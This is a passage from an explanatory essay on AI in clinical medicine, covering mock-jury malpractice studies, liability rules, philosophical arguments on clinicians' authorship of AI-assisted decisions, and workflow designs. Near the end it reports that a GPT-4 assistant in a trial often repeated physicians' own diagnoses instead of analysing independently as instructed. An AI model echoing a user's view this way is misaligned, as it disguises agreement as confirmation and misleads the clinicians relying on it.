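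Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because it favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI tool to suggest chemotherapy doses. The tool recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

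The researchers compared four models of how people might judge the doctor. Each predicts a different pattern of ratings:

| Model | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI | High | Low | High | Low |
| Follow standard care | High | Low | Low | High |
| Follow both | Highest | Lowest | In between | In between |
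| Discretion | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |

Under the last model, jurors defer to the doctor whatever she does. The scholars' warning assumed the second model, but the results best fit the "follow both" model. This pattern does not seem to come from combining one group that favored AI with another that favored standard care, because the ratings did not split into two clusters and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of importance.

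Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German university hospitals. The physicians imagined themselves as medical experts in the case and the others as jurors. The table gives the average ratings from both studies:

| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
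|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the three newer groups judged accepting and rejecting it equally reasonable, within a margin the researchers had set in advance. The 2020 participants slightly favoured accepting it. So a doctor gained no legal protection by rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care.

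Comparing doctors who accepted standard advice with those who rejected it exaggerates the AI's influence, because the doctors who rejected it also gave a nonstandard dose that nobody had recommended. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more revealing. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference for the nonstandard dose was also 1.22 points (5.09 against 3.87). In the 2023 US sample, the difference was 0.42 points for either dose.

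The reward for agreement had therefore shrunk by about two-thirds, although the two studies used different survey panels and slightly different questions. Even the lowest average rating in the newer samples was above the midpoint of 4, so the average participant still leaned towards calling the decision reasonable, and a lower rating in these studies does not mean that participants considered the decision negligent.

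The German physicians' judgments matter most for a system that relies on experts, and they gave AI more weight than the "follow both" label suggests. They rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. The AI's agreement raised their ratings by 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and by a statistically nonsignificant 0.24 points for the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues still thought "follow both" described the physicians best, but acknowledged that the AI influenced these participants comparatively strongly. The physicians were also more lenient overall. Few of them may have had the forensic experience of a court-appointed expert, and everyone in both studies judged the same cancer case.

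### Missed findings before mock juries

Disputes in radiology are more often about something the doctor failed to see than about a choice between treatments, such as a chemotherapy dose. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI and 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed.

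In the other case, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had caught the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

For the brain bleed, the AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist by about 17 percentage points, while its agreement helped by only about six. Participants were divided between two cases and several versions of each, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. The evidence that AI can count against a doctor who disagrees with it is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects one who agrees. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

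The jurors may have been fair, since a radiologist who sees a flag has more information than one who doesn't, and a careful one would look again. But how much a flag should count depends on how often the tool is wrong, and jurors knew only that it had been right this time. If a tool flags 100 scans and only ten contain a bleed, radiologists should dismiss 90 of the flags, yet a jury will hear about the one they wrongly dismissed. When Bernstein's team told participants the AI's error rate, fewer found against the radiologist.

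The order of the radiologist's work also affected the verdict. For a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, Bernstein's team gave 282 adults one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. The AI flagged the scan in both. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, and missed the bleed. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single read, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read. The double-read figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment without AI.

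AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as "passive deference to the machine". But the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions, so deference can't explain the result. Jurors may have given credit for looking twice. Or they may have thought that a radiologist who had already formed a view had a better reason to overrule the AI than one who dismissed its flag. If so, they were rewarding something close to authorship, even though the radiologist's own judgement was wrong.

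To get this benefit, a real radiologist would need a record of the first read and enough time to do both reads. The study doesn't show whether two reads help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the bleed.

### When the doctor's safer choice is worse for the patient

All these experiments began with an injured patient. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's overall risk of liability also depends on how likely the injury is:

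risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a patient is harmed, a jury would hold the doctor liable in 30% of cases if she had accepted the AI's standard advice and in 50% if she had rejected it. If the recommended treatment would harm 20 in every 100 patients like hers, accepting it carries a 6% risk of liability. An alternative that harms 10 in 100 carries a 5% risk, so it is safer for both the patient and the doctor. But an alternative that harms 15 in 100 is still safer for the patient, yet raises the doctor's risk to 7.5%. With these numbers, their interests conflict whenever the alternative would harm between 12 and 20 patients in 100.

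A doctor who is sure the advice is dangerous therefore has little to fear from following her own judgement. The legal pressure to agree is strongest when she thinks her own plan is somewhat better, which may be the more common situation. The calculation also assumes she estimates the harms correctly. If the AI is usually right when they disagree, as it was in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, pressure to agree may protect more patients than it hurts.

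Instead of deciding whether to agree with the AI, a radiologist can often order another test. Bernstein told Bettelheim that AI could encourage this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Radiologists have another reason for caution when the hospital permanently stores the AI's findings with the images, as *Radiologist burnout* describes. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI flagged, the stored flag could be the plaintiff's best evidence, whereas an unnecessary scan after a false alarm is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

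Doctors worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey it also cites, 41% of radiologists expected to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer. Interviewees in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, worried about the legal risk of going against AI advice. One described a case where a suicide-risk tool flags a patient, and the psychiatrist then talks to the patient and forms their own impression. Another asked, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

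Such answers show that doctors worry, but not whether the worry changes how they treat patients. Doctors feared lawsuits before AI, and a doctor who reports stress may still order what she would have ordered anyway. A direct test would give doctors the same cases and AI advice, tell them different things about their legal exposure, and compare their orders.

### The clinician as liability sink

The mock jurors had only a doctor to judge. A real patient can also sue the hospital or the software company, but has reasons to start with the doctor. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. As a liability sink, she absorbs legal responsibility for a recommendation that she did not produce and can't fully examine. For example, a doctor may follow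 a system's recommendation to start insulin for diabetes without knowing that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, yet she may be liable for acting on its advice.

The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, which describes how blame for an accident settles on the nearest human operator. Lawton and colleagues explain why legal claims settle in the same place, at least in England:

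- A claim against a clinician needs less evidence than one against a software company, whose product the patient would have to show was defective.
- The Consumer Protection Act 1987 apparently does not treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware.
- A clinician who loses can seek a contribution from the developer, but the developer's contract may rule that out.

The hospital usually pays the damages, because English law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence. But the patient must first prove that an employee was at fault, so a court can find a doctor negligent even if she never pays anything. The liability sink therefore describes who is found at fault better than it describes who pays.

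Software companies have an incentive to leave the final decision to a clinician. Lawton and colleagues note that a system sold as support for a clinician's decision reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one sold as a diagnostic tool. A contract that leaves the decision to clinicians can also protect the company from liability. In Alabama, Joshua Sampson's widow sued over his death after heart screening at a clinic. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer of the screening software escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The trial court had ruled for all the defendants, including two doctors, without a trial. In 2023 the state's supreme court upheld part of that ruling, reversed part and sent the case back, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion.

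A clause in that licence gave doctors the final authority that nearly all the physicians in the Sermo survey wanted to keep, and the clause protected the company in court.

Actual cases about newer AI are only starting to arrive. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about misuse of AI. A claim is only an allegation, and few precedents show how courts will treat one. Mock jurors read a short online summary. They did not hear rival experts argue over the scan, assess witnesses' credibility or deliberate with other jurors, and their verdicts had no consequences for anyone.

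Research on blame outside the courtroom mostly supports the idea of a sink. According to Bettelheim's summary, Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the perception that the person using the technology controls it. Liu and Li found that lay people blamed a human reviewer less as the AI did more of the work, which is compatible with this because a doctor can receive less blame than before and still receive the most. Shefali Patil, one of the *JAMA Health Forum* researchers, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* that doctors now have to "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain".

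That description suits some cases better than others. The night doctor can examine her patient and remove the fluid, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for not doing so. But she can't discover from the bedside that the alert's developers tested it on too few patients with heart failure. Even when it is reasonable to hold her responsible, the law gives her conflicting incentives. Treating the decision as hers should encourage her to make it herself, but if the evidence from mock jurors carries over to courts, she is usually safer legally when her decision matches the software's. A doctor who accepts standard advice without thinking gets the same legal benefit as one who checks it carefully and agrees.

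### Proposals to move the liability

Doctors' organisations want the law to spread liability more widely. In October 2026 the American Medical Association had a framework that divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targeted indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which settle in advance who covers the losses from a lawsuit.

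In November the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants vendors to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product to be responsible for harmful errors the product causes.

The case for this is strongest where a doctor cannot judge the AI's output. The association gives the example of a physician who may be unable to check a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Bettelheim also mentions triage software that misjudges how ill a patient is without the attending doctor's knowledge. In both cases, the doctor is only nominally the author of the error. Hospitals, too, generally want developers and vendors to be responsible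 for monitoring how the systems perform. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

Disclosing performance data could also help doctors who disagree with AI. They would have a better idea of when to overrule a tool, and their lawyers could tell juries how often it raises false alarms. Hearing this rate made Bernstein's participants more lenient.

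The liability shield could have the opposite effect. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation would be protected because the product arguably injured the patient, but a doctor who rejects a good one would not, because the injury came from her own decision. Agreement would then be safer than it is now. The effect depends largely on how the law defines using a tool "as intended". It could say that a tool meant to support a clinician's judgement is used as intended only when she has assessed the patient and can give her own reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice. She would then have an incentive to think before agreeing, though a court would again have to rely on the record to tell whether she had.

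Lawton and colleagues discuss an alternative proposed by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk through insurance for AI-related damage. Patients would have less need to single out the doctor, so doctors would have less need to protect themselves by agreeing with the AI. But the scheme would remove the reward for agreement only if it also covered doctors who rejected AI advice that turned out to be right.

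## Can a clinician who relies on AI still be the author of the decision?

Pooled insurance would settle who pays for an AI-assisted error, but not whose decision it was. If the night doctor signs the whole order set and the fluid harms her patient, philosophers ask whether she deserves the blame and whether she really decided to give the fluid. Their answers depend on how much control and understanding a person needs to deserve blame or to count as having decided, and partly on whether patients do better when doctors decide for themselves.

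### The argument that authorship is lost

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, start from two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. Under the control condition, a person must have had control over what she did, unless she lost it through recklessness. Under the epistemic condition, she must have understood the action and its likely consequences, unless her ignorance was negligent. Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

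1. A person is fully responsible for a decision only if she meets both conditions.
2. A clinician who follows opaque AI advice has less control over the decision and understands it less well.
3. She is therefore not fully responsible for it.

Their example is the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis. It uses 48 features of a patient's record to recommend doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour period. Because a doctor would choose whether to follow its advice, Habli and colleagues accept that she meets both conditions for that final choice. But interpreting the data is also part of the decision, and she has handed that part to the system. The record does not capture every way a patient loses fluid, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much in their body already. It might also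 base a recommendation on a bizarre blood result that a doctor would dismiss as a sampling error.

This conclusion is about responsibility, and a doctor can be responsible for a decision she didn't author, such as an order she carelessly signs without reading. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) supplies the premise needed to extend the argument to authorship, which is that people exercise their own agency when they know the reasons for an action and adopt them. Someone who approves an opaque recommendation can give no reason except that "the AI said so", and is therefore acting as the system's instrument.

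### Laboratory tests and consultants

Taken at face value, the argument proves too much. Doctors have always relied on laboratory machines they don't control and on specialists whose knowledge they don't share. The table compares three kinds of help the night doctor might get:

| | Lactate result | Cardiologist's opinion | AI recommendation to give fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she receives | A measurement | A judgement, with reasons if she asks | A judgement, often without reasons |
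| How she can check it | Repeat the test | Ask why, and mention anything the cardiologist missed | Examine the patient, and look up how well the software did in tests |
| Whether it weighs the patient's risks | Hardly at all | Yes, and the cardiologist can say how | Yes, usually out of sight |
| Who else answers for a mistake in it | The laboratory | The cardiologist | Disputed |

The doctor controls none of these sources, but she does control what she does with what they give her. That is enough as long as she is free to reject the advice. In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), the software greyed out every action it judged unsafe, and people left with a single option felt less responsible. The software's judgements were always correct. The researchers point to a dilemma, because such restrictions can prevent harm but also remove the genuine responsibility that was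 the reason for having a human overseer. The premise about control is therefore true of systems that force a choice, but not of advice in general.

The premise about understanding is harder to dismiss. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses the philosopher Alex London's reply that doctors' judgements mix experience, association and causal evidence, and may be no easier to explain than a computer's. London thinks a system's proven accuracy in tests matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Patients take drugs without knowing the biochemistry, and doctors use scanners without knowing how the software builds the image.

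Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, think relying on a colleague is different from relying on AI. They argue that a doctor can question a colleague's reasoning because both have the same information and are on "a level cognitive playing field". This idealises medicine, since a junior doctor often can't judge a specialist's reasoning about a rare disease, though she can at least ask to hear it.

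An AI recommendation can be as hard to question as a laboratory result and still decide as much as a consultant's opinion, so comparing it to either one doesn't show that relying on it is harmless. A doctor doesn't need to know how the software works, but she does need to know what it leaves out and how well it performs in patients like hers. Without that knowledge, the argument that a doctor can't be the author of a decision she doesn't understand applies to her.

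Habli and colleagues think the doctor faces a dilemma even when the system only advises. If she takes the time to form her own view, the software adds little, and if she accepts its advice blindly, she weakens both conditions. She could instead check only for information the software doesn't have. The night doctor, for example, could listen to the patient's lungs without redoing the whole sepsis calculation. But using software as a second opinion can reinforce mistakes. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research estimating that in 5% to 30% of decisions, AI output matches a clinician's mistake and the clinician accepts the match uncritically. The rate depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI each are.

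### Responsibility shared with the developer

Smith and colleagues accept that a clinician can't always detect an error, and ask who else should answer for it. In the account they adopt, someone is responsible for the consequences of an action if she acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen them. A software company meets both conditions. Nobody forces it to sell the system, and although it may not be able to predict any particular error, it can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that clinicians will sometimes miss the mistake. Smith and colleagues call this risk "foreseeably unforeseeable".

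Smith and colleagues give the example of a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It wrongly learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals treated patients with asthma so intensively that fewer of them died. Nobody used the program on patients, but if a clinician on a crowded winter ward had followed it and sent such a patient home, Smith and colleagues would hold both the clinician and the company selling the program responsible. A warning to double-check the output would not excuse the company, because it sells the program on the promise of finding things clinicians can't. The company's share of the responsibility would not excuse a clinician who was reckless or followed glaringly dangerous advice.

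This account is persuasive about who should answer for the harm, but it leaves open whose decision it was. The company helped cause the patient's discharge but never decided to discharge him. If the clinician didn't form that decision either, sharing the blame fairly doesn't make either of them its author.

### Diffusion instead of a gap

Bleher and Braun object to the idea that AI leaves a gap where nobody is responsible. They describe a "digital tumour board", named after the meetings at which oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The software scores treatments for breast cancer by how likely physicians were to choose them in similar past cases. If it recommends surgery for a woman who is too frail for it, those who might be responsible include her doctor, the hospital, the developers and the company that supplied the software.

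Bleher and Braun call this diffusion of responsibility, and think it leaves a responsibility gap only when institutions manage it badly. Hospitals already divide responsibility between attending doctors, heads of department and management, and a new technology is a chance to divide it more fairly. The danger is the bystander effect, in which nobody acts because so many others could. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that what is new about AI is its opacity. At an ordinary tumour board, anyone can ask the surgeon to defend her view, but it may be impossible to reconstruct how the software reached its score.

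Diffusion of responsibility also affects authorship differently from blame. A hospital can decide in advance that the head of department answers for the software's errors, much as the law holds owners liable for damage their pets cause. But naming her in a policy doesn't make her the author of a treatment choice.

### Making a recommendation one's own

On the endorsement view, a clinician can become the author of a recommendation she didn't think of herself by adopting it for reasons she accepts, as she might adopt a colleague's idea. Zeiser, whose version focuses on the values behind the advice, uses the same kind of treatment predictor to show when this is impossible. Its score shows what other physicians chose but not what justified the choice, so a doctor can't tell which values she would be endorsing. Explanations help only partly. A heat map can show which area of a scan influenced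 the software, but the radiologist must still decide whether that area was a good reason for the conclusion.

People can easily find reasons for an answer after seeing it. The physicians who gave up correct answers in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues could have explained why, so by a loose standard they endorsed the advice. A stricter standard would also require that the clinician would have rejected the recommendation if her reasons for it had failed. This is the thick sense of causing a decision, and it excludes a doctor who would have signed anyway and found a justification afterwards.

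A doctor's only reason for following a recommendation may be that the software is right more often than she is. This is a better reason than "the AI said so", provided she knows how the software performed in testing and has checked that her patient resembles the people it was tested on. But it is a reason to rely on the software rather than a reason to give this patient two litres of fluid. She is therefore the author of the decision to rely on the software, but not of the treatment decision.

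Zeiser allows for such cases by treating ownership as a matter of degree. Everyone has to trust studies and testimony that rest partly on other people's values. Zeiser thinks machine learning is harder to trust in this way because developers make value judgements at many stages, often by intuition and without a documented method.

### The internal morality of medicine

Omeljančiuk and colleagues think software can never take over some of this work. They build on Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who saw medicine as a moral practice aimed at the good of the sick person. By entering the profession, a clinician publicly promises to use her skill for that purpose. She must then answer three questions about each patient: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done. AI can help with the first two, but the third requires someone who has practical wisdom, the ability to see what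 is right in a particular case, and who can respond to the patient's suffering.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a clinician fails in her duty if she ignores, without justification, a tool that demonstrably reduces errors. But they say she should consult the tool without letting its output replace her own deliberation. She should be an interpreter between the software and the patient rather than a transmitter who passes the output along. Likewise, they want her to remain the author of an AI-drafted note rather than its editor.

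Software's lack of moral agency is not enough to rule out letting its answers settle what to do. A thermometer isn't a moral agent, yet its reading can settle whether a patient has a fever. The argument also depends on the claim that a clinician will answer the third question better. This is partly an empirical claim, and it could be true of a choice about chemotherapy near the end of life but false of an insulin dose.

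Pellegrino's idea can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) also start from his view of medicine as a healing relationship. They reason that if trust, shared decisions and professional roles matter because they promote health, changing some of them could be justified when a different arrangement of patients, clinicians and AI works as well or better.

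### When authorship costs accuracy

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that such an arrangement is close. The essay's opening, which appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists five tasks at which AI already rivals or outperforms physicians: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They then argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who stays in the loop to catch errors will tend to add more errors than she removes.

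A simple sum shows when this is true:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + share of cases in which the doctor rightly departs from it − share in which she wrongly departs

In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians assisted by a language model would have done better by copying its answers. Their final answers rightly departed from the model's 31 times and wrongly departed 67 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. A doctor can be useful without being more accurate than the software overall, but she must be able to recognise the cases in which it is wrong.

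Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence in the essay:

- A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that adding AI helped when humans had been better alone. When AI had been better alone, adding a human made the results significantly worse.
- A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.
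- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them.
- In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Medical Economics notes that Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. But BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also reports the essay's central observation, that AI can do better at complex medical reasoning than people who have access to the same AI.

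The physician Robert Wachter accepts much of this. He agrees that AI given "a curated set of facts" will often beat doctors, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) prints a reply in which Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned the patients online and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than the physicians', even though the physicians had access to them. This is stronger evidence than a written case, but the study compared recommendations rather than patient outcomes, and the physicians may not have used the AI's advice.

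Wachter's remaining objection is that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to hotel doormen, whose value may become clear only after an automatic door has replaced them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure shows how much is at stake, but not how many of those errors AI would avoid or what new ones it would make.

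### Owning the risk

In an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary responding to the idea that AI will replace doctors, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman distinguish diagnosis from what comes after it. They expect AI to keep improving at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that may have no single correct answer. Real patients have combinations of illnesses, social circumstances and goals that trials did not cover, so good doctors often depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

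Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns the risk only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. By this standard, a doctor who signs an order set without reading it doesn't own the risk, even if she accepts all the blame. They also expect a clinician who will answer for the result and see the patient again to weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". Her decisions won't necessarily be better, however, since fear of blame encourages defensive medicine.

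Their claim that doctors are better at fitting care to a patient's life can be tested, and AI may catch up. That wouldn't undermine their other claim, that AI can't own an outcome. But a doctor could take responsibility for a system's results without making each decision, as a manager does for an employee's work. So owning the outcome doesn't by itself require her to override software that is more accurate than she is.

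Deferring to AI seems right for some decisions, such as insulin dosing. Everyone broadly agrees on what a good dose should achieve, and the trial was in real patients. If a doctor's adjustments slow patients' progress, she shouldn't make them just to remain the author of every dose. She and the patient can still choose the blood-sugar target and decide whether to use the system.

The duty to consult software without deferring to it is harder to defend when a clinician's departures from its advice do more harm than good. In that case, a morality directed at the patient's good gives her a reason to stop departing. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would reply that accuracy across a population doesn't settle what is right for one person. That reply works when the clinician has relevant information that the software lacks, such as the crackles in the patient's lungs or her dread of intensive care. When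 the clinician has nothing to add, the software's track record is usually the better guide.

### Explaining, apologising and making exceptions

The difference between an author and a user matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose that in the invented case the fluid has filled the patient's lungs and her daughter asks what happened. The table gives hypothetical examples of an author, a doctor with good grounds for relying on the software, and a user.

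| | Author of the treatment | Author of the reliance | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | "I thought the infection was more dangerous than the fluid, and I was wrong." | "I relied on a system that does well in tests. I should have checked how it does in heart failure." | "The system recommended fluid for sepsis." |
| Apologises | For her judgement about this patient | For trusting the software too far | For what happened |
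| Considers an exception next time | Asks whether the treatment suits the patient | Asks whether the software suits the patient | Asks whether the rules allow it |

All three might be telling the truth. The user's explanation is the least useful to the daughter, because it doesn't tell her why anyone thought the fluid was right for her mother. Habli and colleagues consider it reasonable for a patient to ask why clinicians followed a recommendation they couldn't control or fully understand. The doctor in the middle column can answer that question, even though she can't explain the recommendation.

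A clinician who authored a decision can also make a real apology for it, because she admits a fault of her own. One who only used the AI can sincerely regret the harm, and even apologise for the hospital, without admitting a mistake in her own thinking. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own, which differs from a bystander's sorrow. A clinician who feels only the bystander's sorrow has distanced herself from an action she still performed. Ranisch and Salloch expect patients to look to doctors to explain or guarantee the results as AI agents take on more steps, so doctors would often have to apologise on a system's behalf.

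Clinicians who act as authors of their decisions can do the most good, and the most harm, when they make exceptions to the model's advice. A clinician who simply uses the model may never notice that a patient needs an exception, or may notice and wait for permission. An author is readier to act, but when physicians in Chanda's study departed from the model, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. Willingness to make exceptions helps patients only if the clinician has good reasons for them and listens when someone challenges those reasons.

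*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that patients can provide the challenge, as "fellow workers" who ask questions and test the doctor's reasoning. Research on accountability suggests that people think more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know which ones. If the daughter had asked beforehand whether so much fluid was safe for her mother's heart, the doctor would have needed an answer specific to this patient. According to the paper, inviting patients to reason with the doctor does not make them liable for the outcome. The paper also reports that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by making users more accountable had little success, so the patient's questions may not be enough.

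### Whether moral skill fades without practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people acquire moral skills by using them and can lose them if machines take over the work that exercises them. The idea draws on Aristotle, who thought people become just by doing just things. In clinicians, this "moral deskilling", as Vallor calls it, would affect the ability to notice that a patient is frightened, to weigh one harm against another, or to see that a rule doesn't fit. A doctor who approves the standard fluid order for years might still be allowed to make an exception but become worse at recognising which patients need one.

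Vallor's case is mainly philosophical, and much of its plausibility comes from the comparison with other skills. The study in which doctors detected fewer adenomas after getting used to AI was about spotting growths, and it could not prove that they had lost a skill. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also cite evidence that clinicians can pick up errors from skewed AI recommendations and repeat them later without the AI. That shows a lasting influence on judgement, but not a decline in compassion or moral perception.

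Moral skill may not fade in the same way, because a doctor uses it in every conversation with a patient, not just when choosing a treatment. If software drafts her notes and adjusts insulin doses, she could have more of those conversations. Vallor herself allows that technology might strengthen moral skills as well as weaken them. The risk is probably greater for trainees, who may never learn to make difficult trade-offs if they always see the recommendation first. A study could follow trainees with different levels of AI support and occasionally give them a case in which the standard recommendation is accurate for most patients but wrong for this one. It would need to record whether they notice the problem, as well as what they order.

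## Workflows designed to keep clinicians judging for themselves

Trainees who always see the AI's recommendation first may never learn to make difficult trade-offs. The obvious remedy is to show the recommendation later. Other remedies change what appears on the screen, what clinicians must do before they can accept a recommendation, or what employers do with clinicians' choices. Researchers have measured how several of these designs affect accuracy and time, but they have rarely asked clinicians whether the decision felt like their own.

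### Deciding before the advice arrives

A clinician who records her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and if she then changes her mind, the record shows it. In the invented sepsis case, the night doctor would enter her own plan before the order set appeared. She could still adopt the software's explanation, but it would no longer be the first one she considered.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first.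 The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI their answers and kept or revised them.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who answered first had scored 75% before seeing any AI output, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. Answering first therefore didn't make these physicians more accurate, and it may have made them less so. The trial did not measure whether they felt ownership of their decisions.

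Part of the problem was that the AI often repeated the physician's view, although it was supposed to reach its own before considering hers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received them and 3% of the time when it had not. Repeating her diagnoses adds little information, and she may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers, and having physicians decide first might then work better.

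Physicians may also hold on to a first answer once they have written it down, which makes them less open to good advice as well as bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, where everyone answered first, physicians kept a wrong answer in more than a third of the cases in which the model had the right one.

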